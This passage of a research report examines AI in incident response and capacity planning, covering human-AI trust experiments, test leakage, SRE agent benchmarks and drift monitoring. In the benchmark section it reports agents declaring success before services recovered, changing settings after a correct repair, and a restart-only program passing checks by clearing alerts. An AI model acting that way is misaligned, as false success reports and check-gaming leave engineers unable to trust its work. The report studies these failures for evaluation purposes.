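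The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but participants followed its misleading predictions even on those cases. Adding notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data the notes marked didn't support the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right, so the researchers don't blame laziness.

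The results don't show that the AI would make nurses perform worse on average. Suppose every prediction either improved performance by about 60%, as the best ones did, or reduced it by about 108%, as the worst did. Nurses would still gain on average if more than about 64% of the predictions were good, and a useful algorithm should meet that threshold. The school's case therefore depends on how much harm the bad predictions do, and a missed emergency can do a great deal of harm.

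### From patients to production systems

Severity rating resembles the experiment more than any other part of incident triage does. In both, a person looks at measurements, sees a machine's estimate and decides how much to worry. Both also have frequent false alarms, and a wrong "low risk" label can lead people to look elsewhere while the problem grows. The finding about notes is also relevant, because vendors of AI agents rely on explanations and cited evidence to keep engineers alert to mistakes.

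The effect may be larger or smaller for engineers. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced professionals behave. Participants also judged fixed records of past cases, whereas an engineer can query more telemetry, ask a colleague, or undo a suspicious change and see whether the errors stop.

Capacity planning resembles the nursing experiment less than incident triage does. A planner usually has days to question a forecast but often waits months to learn whether it was right, and so gets little of the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential to skill. The experiment gives no evidence about the effect of such delays.

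### What is known about engineers

The evidence on engineers is less direct. The 10% time saving in Google's A/B tests is an average over all incidents, whether the AI's hypothesis was right or wrong, so it can't show whether engineers recovered from bad advice. Adobe's study tested agents and engineers separately, so it doesn't show how an engineer would perform with an agent's diagnosis.

A controlled 2025 study by METR, an AI evaluation group, measured how AI affected software developers' speed, though on programming tasks rather than incident triage. Developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. Still, the developers' misjudgment is a reason to time engineers instead of asking them whether a tool helps.

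A larger body of evidence covers older kinds of automation. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 public incident reports from a collection called the VOID for words such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search produced 459 reports, from which Nash selected 189 for the final analysis. Nash recorded what the automation had done in each incident, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

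People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved automation. Automation often played several roles in an incident and sometimes unexpectedly made it worse. These findings support the school's claim that companies still need skilled engineers after they automate.

However, the collection leaves out most of automation's successes, because companies seldom publish a report when a load balancer shifts traffic away from a broken server and no customer notices. The 75% figure is therefore not a failure rate for automation in general. It is also weak evidence about language models, because most of the automation in Nash's search, such as load balancers and deployment systems, follows fixed rules.

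### What Allspaw and Long recommend

Allspaw and Long answered practical questions at Incident Fest 2026, an event for people who handle incidents. Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, published a selection of their answers for Uptime Labs in August. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.)

Long favours giving AI read-only access during incidents. Long considered an exception for trivial cases and rejected it, because any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. Engineers are already confused during an incident, and an agent that does something strange gives them a second problem to solve.

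Long sees plenty of useful work for AI within that limit. AI can help engineers explain what a system is doing during a long incident, and could help them spot patterns. It could also help the person in charge decide which expert to call and notice who has worked long enough to need a break. Few of the triage models built so far address these tasks.

Read-only access prevents an agent from breaking anything directly, but the agent can still lead engineers to make bad decisions. The AI in the nursing experiment had no power to act, yet it made people's decisions much worse. A company that adopts Long's rule would still need to test how its engineers respond when the agent gives a wrong answer.

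Checking the answers also takes time. Engineers know which colleagues to trust, so they can quickly judge a brief remark from one of them. In Long's experience, evaluating a lengthy AI-written answer during an incident takes much more effort, and the AI sounds confident even when it is wrong. Allspaw notes that an AI-written timeline for an incident review may save hours, but that its readers don't know which events the AI left out or why.

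Long suggests choosing a tool by finding out what the company really hopes to gain, then running a pilot and asking the engineers what they think. Their opinions are good evidence of whether a tool is annoying but weak evidence of whether it saves time, as the METR study shows. Allspaw cited that study in reply to someone who said AI had saved a lot of time in incident reviews. A pilot that includes some wrong answers and times the engineers would be much more informative.

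### When a person makes a good model worse

Supporters of automation can use the school's argument to oppose human approval. If a person with AI can do worse than a person alone, the pair can also do worse than the AI alone, in which case the approval step only adds errors and delay. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; revised November 2025) provides strong evidence for this.

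In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference answers.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its estimates with theirs in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But when radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their average accuracy did not significantly improve, and they took 4% longer. Their assessments moved about 18% closer to the AI's estimates, so they hadn't ignored it. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%.

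To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. Let $O$ be the radiologist's odds of disease before seeing the AI's estimate, $O'$ the odds afterwards, and $R$ the factor by which the estimate should change the odds. Leaving out a constant, the model is

$$\ln O' = b \ln R + d \ln O$$

Someone who weighs both sources correctly has $b = d = 1$. In the version that best fitted the data, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.87, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's estimate should multiply the odds by 16. The correct answer is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. With the fitted weights, the radiologist ends up at about 38%.

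Giving the AI too little weight wouldn't by itself make anyone worse off, because the radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30%. That should usually reassure the radiologist. But a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence notices that 30% is well above the usual 10%, and becomes more worried.

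Agarwal and colleagues used this explanation to sort the assessments by whether AI advice should help or harm, then checked whether it did. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the right answer, and it averaged about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted effect of AI advice | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 24.7% | −0.111 |
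| Could help or harm | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Harms | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The three changes cancel almost exactly when weighted by their shares of the assessments. There is therefore almost no average effect, despite large gains on a quarter of the assessments and smaller losses on most of the others.

The best arrangement in this experiment was to divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. When the AI was confident that there was no disease, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI did better still on its own. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without its advice. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the best plan would give radiologists about half the cases if missing the disease was very harmful, and would show them the AI's estimate in only a minority of those.

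A triage system built this way would route an incident automatically when the model's confidence is high, and otherwise send it to an engineer without showing the model's guess. Microsoft's Scout instead showed its weak answers beside a warning that engineers didn't read. In capacity planning, people can count the same evidence twice. If a planner sees rising use on a graph and adds extra headroom to a forecast that already includes the rise, the company buys too much capacity. Adjusting for a marketing campaign missing from the model's data avoids this problem because the planner is adding new information, as the radiologists did with clinical history.

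The nurses trusted the AI too much and the radiologists too little, but in both experiments people failed to recognise when its advice was worth following. The radiology results support the school's main claim, since nobody could have predicted them from the AI's accuracy or the radiologists' credentials. To fix this, Woods and colleagues want to redesign the tools so that people can recognise errors, while Agarwal and colleagues would have either a person or the AI make most decisions alone, unless people learn to combine the evidence properly. If radiologists did so, a radiologist working with AI would be the best choice for many more cases.

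Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI. An engineer can ask a language model for its evidence and rerun the query. The radiologists had only a single percentage and could not do this. Engineers also often have information that the model lacks, which makes their involvement more valuable.

Dividing the work also brings back Bainbridge's problem. Engineers would get good practice from diagnosing incidents without help, but they would see only the ones the model couldn't handle reliably. The radiologists completed at most four sessions, so the experiment can't show how years of such work would affect their skills. A company that divides incidents this way would be wise to keep giving engineers some the model could have handled.

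## Do test scores predict performance in production?

To divide incidents between a model and its engineers, a company needs to know how accurate the model will be on future incidents. Supporters of automation rely on test scores, such as the F1 of 0.98 that Microsoft's Scout achieved. Critics say that many tests are easier than production, so their scores overstate how well the models will perform. The critics are largely right about older tests, which often let answers leak into the training data. On newer, stricter tests, the best agents still fail more than a third of the time, but these tests measure diagnosis and repair more than routing or severity rating.

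### How answers leak into a test

Data leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. A random split is a common cause. Researchers gather past incidents, shuffle them, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. Faults often recur until engineers repair them, so near-copies of one incident can end up on both sides:

| Date | Incident | Random split | Time-ordered split |
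|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Expired certificate blocks logins | Training | Training |
| 5 March | Same certificate fault | Test | Training |
| 9 March | Same certificate fault | Training | Training |
| 2 April | New gateway release drops requests | Test | Test |
| 4 April | Same gateway fault | Training | Test |

Under the random split, the model can get both test incidents right by matching their wording to a training incident. For the incident of 2 April, the matching training incident happened two days later. The time-ordered split trains on March and tests on April, so the model has no example of the gateway fault, just as it would have had none on 2 April.

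A test can include recurring faults. If the certificate fault came back in April, recognising it from the March incidents would be a success. But the test should use the date engineers closed each incident to decide when a model can learn from it. An incident that opened on 30 March and closed on 3 April has no confirmed answer on 1 April.

The incident's text can also contain the answer. A closed report includes the discussion in which engineers found the cause, and often a title or severity that they corrected later. A note such as "the switch rebooted, passing to networking" makes the prediction easy, but nobody had written it when the incident opened. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model on the report as it stood at the time of the prediction.

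Telemetry causes a similar problem if the model can read measurements taken after the alert, when the fault may have spread or an engineer may have restarted the faulty server. ResolveAI avoided this when training SRE-1 by cutting off the data at the moment of the alert.

Test answers can also leak through the past incidents that a model looks up. In *TriCalRAG* (2026), Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary gave language models three similar past incidents with their correct answers. They excluded the test incident from the search, but acknowledge that near-duplicates may have remained. Each incident was only five lines of a log, so another five lines from the same failure could reveal the answer.

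### How much a random split flatters a model

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on two public datasets. One covers 28 days of jobs on a Google cluster, and the task was to predict which jobs would fail. The other covers a year of disk readings from the storage company Backblaze, and the task was to predict which disks would fail in the following week. Failures are rare in both, at about 1.5% of jobs and 0.07% of disk samples.

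The main score was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-failure. With 70% of the data used for training, the average AUC for the Google jobs was 0.98 under a random split and 0.94 under a time-ordered split. For the disks, the averages were 0.99 and 0.91, respectively.

Even a drop from 0.98 to 0.94 can matter a lot in practice. The counts that Lyu and colleagues give for their best Google model imply recall of about 74% under the random split and 55% under the time-ordered split. A company that trusted the random split would expect to miss about a quarter of the failing jobs, but the time-ordered split suggests it would miss nearly half.

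In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested which split better predicts later performance. They developed five kinds of model on the first half of each dataset, using both ways of splitting, and kept the second half as a stand-in for production. On the Google data, the random split overestimated a neural network's later AUC by 0.045, compared with only 0.004 for the time-ordered split. For a tuned random forest on the disk data, the random split gave 0.986 and later performance was 0.923, while the time-ordered split gave 0.934 and later performance was 0.927.

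They also report effect sizes as Cliff's delta, which compares every score from one set of runs with every score from the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first score is higher minus the share in which it is lower, and values of 0.474 or more count as large. Every random split had a large effect, but so did most of the time-ordered ones. Cliff's delta measures how consistently two sets of scores differ, and a tiny difference can be very consistent over 100 runs, so the gaps in AUC are the better guide.

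Job and disk failures are easier to define than the right team for an incident, so these figures don't apply directly to triage. Triage models probably also score lower when tested in time order, since the F1 of Microsoft's Scout did, though it stayed above 0.9 with frequent retraining. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) reports that most models did worse under a time-ordered split, although the best two reached an F1 of about 77% on an industrial system.

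### Time order is not always enough

A time-ordered split can produce a biased sample at the end of the data, where cases without a known outcome are left out. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, dropped all Google jobs that started on the last day. Failing jobs tend to end sooner than successful ones, so far too many of the last day's jobs with a known outcome had failed. Similarly, if a test uses only closed incidents, the most recent ones will be those that engineers resolved quickly, and these are probably easier to route.

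Cases with the same origin can also have the same outcome. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how soon programmers will remove lines of code. The model scored 0.83 when the data was split by file, which put lines from the same change in both the training and test sets. The score fell to about 0.75 when the split kept each change together, and to 0.72 when the data was split by time. Similarly, a single outage can set off 40 alerts, and a test should keep them all on the same side of the split. The paper recommends repeating the test from several cut-off dates and reporting how much the scores vary.

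If a capacity model has to predict the use of new virtual machines, researchers should put all of each machine's data in either the training set or the test set. Splitting the data by time puts a machine's earlier readings in training and its later ones in the test. *Towards A Domain-Customized Automated Machine Learning Framework For Networks and Systems* (2020) warns that a model tested this way scores well because it was trained on data from the same machines, and does much worse on machines that weren't in its training data. In general, the test should withhold whatever the model will lack when the company uses it.

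### Wrong answers in the answer key

Every triage score depends on reference answers, which usually come from the team recorded on the closed incident. Those records contain mistakes, as Microsoft found with both Scout and DeepTriage. Records of which developer fixed a bug can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that the person who fixed a bug may lack permission to change the code, in which case the record names the colleague who submitted the fix.

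Random mistakes in incident records make a good model look worse than it is. If the record names the wrong team in 10% of incidents, a perfect model scores 90%. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as naming the team that closed an incident instead of the one that solved it, are more dangerous because a model can learn to repeat them and score well above 90%. A company that chose between this model and the perfect one by score would pick the worse model. Time-ordered testing doesn't help, because the pattern is the same before and after the cut-off date.

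The remedy is a gold standard, a set of incidents whose answers experts have checked independently. Zhao and colleagues found that triage research often lacks one, as well as agreed task definitions, metrics and ways of preparing data. Companies keep nearly all incident data private to protect trade secrets, security and users' privacy, so most studies use public bug reports from projects such as Mozilla and Eclipse. These datasets often contain 100,000 to 500,000 reports, but they lack the telemetry and time pressure of a live incident. Outsiders can't check a company's own accuracy figures, so those figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

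### Averages that hide a failing service

Even with perfect reference answers, an overall score can hide failures. Suppose a company compares a routing model with its engineers' first assignments on 1,000 incidents:

| Service | Incidents | Model right | Engineers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 800 | 95% | 85% |
| Network | 150 | 90% | 80% |
| Payments | 50 | 40% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 91.5% | 84.5% |

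The model leads by 7 points overall, but it would send payment incidents to the wrong team most of the time. A smaller test might not detect this. If the test had only 10 payment incidents and the model got 8 right, its true accuracy on such incidents could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Rare kinds of incident therefore need a longer test, or extra cases from earlier years.

Researchers sometimes make rare cases common in a test, but this can inflate the score of a program that predicts the rare case every time. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, half of the incidents were anomalies, so a program that labelled everything an anomaly would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Their two main models averaged lower F1 scores, 0.64 and 0.56. Such a program would be useless in production, where most log lines are normal. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend also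 reporting how often a model predicts an anomaly.

Root cause analysis offers the best evidence on how far an average can mislead. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on 778 cases from 11 systems in three public benchmarks. For each pair of methods, they calculated the average lead of one over the other and its spread, meaning the standard deviation of the lead across systems. If method A leads method B by 12, 10 and 8 points on three systems, the average lead is 10 and the spread is 2. Leads of 30, 10 and −10 points also average 10, but their spread is 20, and a company running the third system would do better with method B.

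Leaderboards usually show only the average. Among published methods, Hu and colleagues found 15 leads larger than their spread, and 14 of them held on every system. Of the 8 leads smaller than their spread, 6 reversed on at least one system. On several systems, a basic method supplied with the benchmark or a simple rule, such as picking the measurement that had changed most, beat every published method.

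Some scores were wrong for more mundane reasons. One method depended on a function missing from a newer version of a software library. With that version, it listed the suspects in the order of the input file's columns in all 30 test cases, instead of stopping with an error. This never happened with the older version. Another method scored 0.96 on one application with one of the benchmark's two data tables and 0.58 with the other, and the benchmark's own program read a different table from the one its documentation described. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on root cause analysis and found that none came with enough results for others to check its main comparisons without rerunning the methods.

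### Benchmarks of operations agents

Live benchmarks avoid some of these problems. Researchers break real software on purpose, so they know the cause, and then check whether an agent can find or repair it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) exposes an agent to about 60 overlapping faults in a single run. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an hour for each of 20 tasks. ITBench-AA, from Artificial Analysis (2026) and IBM, uses recorded data instead and tests only whether an agent can identify the cause of the failure.

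| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym, 90 problems | Correct cause and a healthy system | 60.7%, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
| SRE-Marathon, about 60 faults a run | Part credit for grouping alerts, locating the fault and repairing it | 41.3 out of 100, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 |
| Incident-Arena, 20 tasks | A lasting repair with no forbidden changes | 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra |
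| ITBench-AA, 59 tasks | Correct causes named from recorded data | 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol |

Scores have risen quickly. Agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios in the original *ITBench* of 2025, although that benchmark also required a repair. When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. On Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol has 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. Fu and colleagues tested newer models than SREGym did, but those models still fail often.

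SREGym uses a language model to judge an agent's diagnosis and a program to check its repair. The language model answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began. It agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses, while two other judges agreed on 85 and 88. The agents did worst on the 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, succeeded from start to finish on 63.7% of the problems taken from older benchmarks and 17.9% of those with new kinds of failure. An older benchmark would badly overstate what the agent can do for a company whose incidents look more like the new ones.

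Production systems also have minor disturbances unrelated to the incident. When Clark and colleagues added some, such as brief network delays, Claude Code's overall success rate fell from 60.7% to 53.7%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly and sometimes ignored evidence of the real fault because it didn't fit their explanation.

SRE-Marathon adds time pressure. A new fault begins every minute or so, about six are active at once, and each lasts only four to twelve minutes. The agent can read the alerts and act every two minutes. Tian and colleagues give a third of the credit for linking a fault to the right alerts, a third for also naming the faulty service and what is wrong with it, and a third for also repairing it. The best method used fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose them. It linked 77.5% of faults to alerts and located 49.1%, but repaired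 only 1.7%. A fixed runbook without a language model came second, with 33.5 points.

This is a harsh test of repair. In one run, Claude Code began the correct repair two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late to count. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load heavier than in a typical hour of production, and they tested cheap models to keep each run under $8. The comparison with the runbook is more informative because the same deadlines applied to both.

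Incident-Arena has the strictest definition of a repair. After the agent finishes, the service must stay fast and reliable for three minutes under continuing traffic. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent must not have damaged data or changed anything outside its permissions. An agent can pass looser checks without fixing the fault. Clark and colleagues report that a program that just kept restarting services could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in the original *ITBench*, because restarting cleared the alert.

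Across 3,000 trials, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% over all its settings and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. With only 20 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. The main results of the three live benchmarks also don't include a score for engineers, so they compare agents with each other but don't show whether a company would do better to use people. Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark that included people, who repaired 93.4% of scenarios safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

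### Finding the cause, fixing it and routing it

Diagnosis and repair are separate skills. In SREGym, agents that diagnosed a failure correctly went on to repair it in 68–89% of cases, depending on the agent and the amount of noise. Agents that diagnosed it wrongly still repaired it in 22–62% of cases. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied a fix that happened to work, while others noticed that the failure continued and tried something else. These repairs help users, but they can leave the wrong cause in the incident record, and the next model may train on it.

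Agents in Incident-Arena took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of trials they took every action in the reference solution. Yet 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while there was still a backlog of requests. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings after the correct repair. A model that can identify the cause of an incident may therefore be useful for advice long before it is safe to let it act.

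These results are weaker evidence about routing. The closest measure to a routing score is from SRE-Marathon, where the best method located 49.1% of faults. If each service has one owner, locating the faulty service is enough to choose the team. But routing can be easier than diagnosis, since a model may identify the right team without knowing what went wrong. It can also be harder, because a customer's complaint may not name any service, and the customer's own equipment may be at fault. In one SREGym problem, disk errors caused an application to fail, and Stratus and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application's code in every run. In a company with a separate hardware team, that mistake would have sent the incident to the wrong team.

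None of the four benchmarks scores severity rating. SREGym comes closest, with a problem in which one fault affects users and another affects only a monitoring service, so the agent has to recognise which is more urgent. Fu and colleagues point out that neither their benchmark nor SREGym includes cases in which the right response is to change nothing. Without such cases, a benchmark can't show whether an agent would correctly close false alarms, which is one of the main tasks vendors want to automate.

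### Testing a capacity forecast

Researchers should test a capacity model using only the data a planner would have had on the date of the forecast. To test two-week forecasts, for example, they could train the model on data up to 30 June and compare its forecast with the next two weeks of data. They would then move the date to 7 July, retrain and repeat until the data ran out. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) uses a similar design for models that predict failures. It divides three years of disk data into months, starts by training on the first 18 and tests on each later month in turn.

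Each forecast must use only information that was available when it was made. It can include a marketing campaign the company had already planned, but not one that someone added to the calendar later. Interpolating across gaps in telemetry can also cause leakage, because it uses the value after the gap, which may have been recorded after the forecast date.

Long-range forecasts can be tested independently only a few times. Suppose a company has four years of data and uses the first two to train a model that forecasts hardware needs a year ahead. It can start a test forecast at the end of every month and get 13 results, but these overlap so much that they cover only two separate years. One unusual year could make a poor model look excellent. A triage model can be tested on thousands of incidents over the same period, so its test score is much better evidence of how it will perform in production.

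The choice of score matters as well, since an average error can hide a missed peak. Suppose a company keeps 20 spare machines and tests two forecasts over 100 hours. Forecast A is off by 2 machines in 98 hours, but 50 machines too low in the two busiest hours. Its average error is

$$\frac{98 \times 2 + 2 \times 50}{100} = 2.96$$

Forecast B is 5 machines too high in every hour, so its average error is 5. Forecast A looks better on this measure, but it leaves the company 30 machines short in each of the two busiest hours, while forecast B never causes a shortage.

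Forecasts also tend to be worst at peaks, as Diao and colleagues found at Amazon. A useful test therefore repeats the company's actual decision on each past date, adding the usual headroom to the forecast and counting the hours when demand would have exceeded the total. It should also report the largest shortage and the cost of idle machines, because a forecast that is always far too high can avoid every shortage.

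### A test that both sides could accept

Shadow mode can settle much of this dispute, because a model that answers live incidents as they arrive can't have trained on the future. ResolveAI already recommends it to customers. The result will convince critics only if the company designs the test carefully. For incident triage, it could work as follows:

1. Before the test starts, the company fixes the rules for scoring and for any retraining.
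2. The model answers each new incident when it opens. The system saves the answer, the time and everything the model could read.
3. Engineers handle the incident as usual, without seeing the model's answer, so that it can't influence their decision or the final record.
4. Reviewers who don't know which answer came from the model determine the correct team and severity. They check every incident on which the model and the engineers disagreed, along with a random sample of the others, because both may have been wrong.
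5. The company compares the model with the engineers' first decisions, separately for each service, severity and type of incident.

Alerts that the model would have closed need particular attention, because the earlier estimate for Adobe allowed only about 3% of closures to be wrong, or 0.3% if each mistake is very expensive. If a test finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases, at 95% confidence. The company would therefore need about 100 closures without a mistake to support the 3% limit, and about 1,000 to support the 0.3% limit. At the rate of Adobe's study, collecting 1,000 alerts would take almost a year, even without dividing them by type.

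Shadow mode can't show whether a repair would have worked, because the agent never carries it out. A company has to test repairs on a copy of its systems, with checks like those in Incident-Arena. Shadow mode also can't show how engineers would respond to the model's advice, which requires testing engineers and the model together.

To check capacity forecasts, the company can save each one when the model makes it, then later compare it with actual demand and with the planners' own forecast from the same day. This takes only weeks for autoscaling. For hardware ordered a year ahead, a single result takes more than a year, so most of the evidence has to come from testing the model on past dates.

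## Can monitoring detect a model that is getting worse?

A model that passes its shadow test can still get worse later, as Microsoft's Scout did in the weeks when its accuracy fell to 50%. Some researchers think software can detect the decline by tracking the model's input data or error rate. Others think people have to keep checking individual cases, because the data can look normal while the answers are wrong. The evidence suggests that software monitoring works fairly well when the right answer becomes known without anyone checking cases, as it usually does for a capacity forecast, but badly when nobody learns the right answer, as when an agent wrongly closes an alert.

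### Errors that never reach the records

Counting a model's errors requires labels, meaning the correct answers. For a routing model, these arrive only when engineers resolve the incidents, and misrouted incidents take the longest to resolve. Suppose correctly routed incidents close after one day and misrouted ones after ten. If the misrouting rate doubles today, the records will show roughly the old rate for the next ten days.

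For some alerts, the correct label is never recorded. When an agent closes an alert, it is recorded as having needed no action. A program that scores the agent against its own records will count every closure as correct, even if one in ten was a real fault. Engineers will discover the mistake only if the fault triggers another alert and they connect the two.

Capacity records have a different gap, because measured use can't exceed the capacity a service has. Suppose a service has 100 machines:

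| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines needed | 80 | 95 | 130 | 150 | 90 | 109 |
| Machines in use | 80 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

If demand is 130 machines in hour 3 and 150 in hour 4 but only 100 are available, the records show 100 in use in both hours, and a forecast of 100 looks perfect. A model retrained on these records will learn that demand peaks at 100 and recommend 100 machines again. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (2026) models a cloud provider with this limited view of demand. When use equals capacity, the provider learns only that demand was at least that high.

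Hotels have the same problem, since a full hotel's bookings don't show how many more rooms it could have sold. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) lists standard ways to estimate the missing demand, most of which assume that demand follows a known type of distribution. Suppose the service uses all 100 machines in 16% of hours, and its median use is 80. If demand is normally distributed, 100 machines is one standard deviation above the median, so the standard deviation is 20. The 99th percentile of demand is then 80 + 2.33 × 20, or about 127 machines, whereas the 99th percentile of recorded use is 100. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which can't be checked above 100 machines because recorded use stops there.

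Acting on a correct prediction can also remove the evidence that it was correct. Suppose a model warns that ten servers will fail, and engineers move the work elsewhere and repair the servers. None fails, but perhaps seven would have. If the company records all ten as false alarms, the model's precision appears to be zero, and retraining teaches it to ignore real warning signs. If it records all ten as failures, the model trains on three false labels. *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (2024) identifies this as a cause of falling accuracy in models that predict cloud failures, because each retraining adds more unreliable labels. A company could get some reliable labels by leaving a few randomly chosen servers alone after a warning, but only where a failure would do little harm.

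Capacity forecasts mostly avoid this last problem. Buying machines prevents a shortage without changing how many machines customers need, so planners can still compare the forecast with demand, as long as there was enough capacity to meet that demand.

### Five ways to keep a model current

If the labels do arrive, a company can track errors and decide when to retrain. In their 2023 paper, Lyu and colleagues compared five strategies on records of jobs at Google and Alibaba and of disks at Backblaze. The models predicted which jobs or disks would fail. Each started with the first half of the data, and new data then arrived by the day for Google, the week for Alibaba and the month for Backblaze. The strategies were:

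- **No updates.** The company keeps using the original model.
- **Periodic retraining.** It trains a new model whenever a new period's data arrive, and drops the oldest period.
- **Drift-guided retraining.** It retrains only when a drift detector raises an alarm.
- **Ensembles.** It trains a small model on each period and combines their votes. One version gives more weight to models that did well on the latest data.
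- **Online learning.** It adjusts the existing model as new examples arrive, without starting again.

These data drifted a lot. Alibaba's weekly job failure rate ranged from 21.5% to 39.1%, and Backblaze's disk failure rate fell from 0.19% to 0.01% in 16 months before rising to about 0.09%.

The researchers tried three drift detectors. One, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), remembers the period with the lowest error rate, $p_{\min}$, and its standard deviation, $s_{\min}$. For a new period with $n$ cases and error rate $p$, it calculates $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ and raises an alarm if

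$$p + s \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

The first detector raises an alarm if the error rate rises from a low of 3% to about 3.3%, when both periods contain 10,000 cases. The second tests whether accuracy in the newest period differs from earlier accuracy by more than chance would explain. The third is slow because it retrains the model on 100 random shuffles of two neighbouring periods to test whether their order matters.

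The table shows results for random forests, except in the last row, where online learning needs its own kind of model. The scores are AUC, and the times are totals for the disk data on one processor core.

| Strategy | Google jobs | Alibaba jobs | Backblaze disks | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 5 min | 4 min |
| Periodic retraining | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 102 min | 4 min |
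| Drift-guided (DDM) | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 35 min | 4 min |
| Weighted ensemble | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 98 min | 72 min |
| Online learning (AUE) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 24 min | 1,056 min |

Periodic retraining was the safest choice. It beat leaving the model without updates on all three datasets and for all five types of model tested. The gain was small for a strong model on the Google data and large for a weak one on the Backblaze disk data, where logistic regression's score rose from 0.69 to 0.86. Drift-guided retraining usually did about as well with far fewer updates. Retraining guided by DDM happened 77–85% less often than the daily schedule on the Google data and 65–82% less often than the monthly schedule on the Backblaze data.

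Online learning did best on the disks and worst on the jobs. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it can follow the gradual changes in disk failures but not the sudden changes in job failures. It took over 17 hours to predict the disk failures. That may be acceptable for a forecast covering 18 months of daily readings, but a slow model is a poor choice for live alerts.

Lyu and colleagues measured stability as the standard deviation of a model's scores across periods, divided by their average. For random forests on the disk data, periodic retraining reduced this variation by 45.5% and DDM by 32.1%. On Alibaba's data, the weighted ensemble reduced it by 62.4% and periodic retraining by only 11.2%. Alibaba's data allowed only three updates, so those results are less certain. More accurate combinations of model and strategy were generally also more stable.

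A single retraining sometimes made a model worse in the next period. The researchers therefore simulated an ideal strategy that could see one period ahead and retrained only when doing so would help in that period. For a neural network on the disk data, this strategy improved on the model without updates by 7.0%, while periodic retraining improved on it by 7.8%. An update with no immediate benefit can still help later, so the first week after each update is a poor basis for judging a retraining schedule.

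These results are good evidence that tracking a model's errors works when outcomes are known. All three detectors need the right answer for every case, which here is known from whether the job or disk failed. Nobody acted on the predictions, so no prevented failures distorted the records. A triage model has neither advantage. DDM would save some computing time, but engineers would still have to label every incident.

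### ING's drift detector

ING retrained its 16 capacity models, two for each of eight machines, every month. Its data scientists would have preferred to retrain them more often, but each update takes computing time, and the bank must validate the new model before using it. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested whether a drift detector could replace the monthly schedule.

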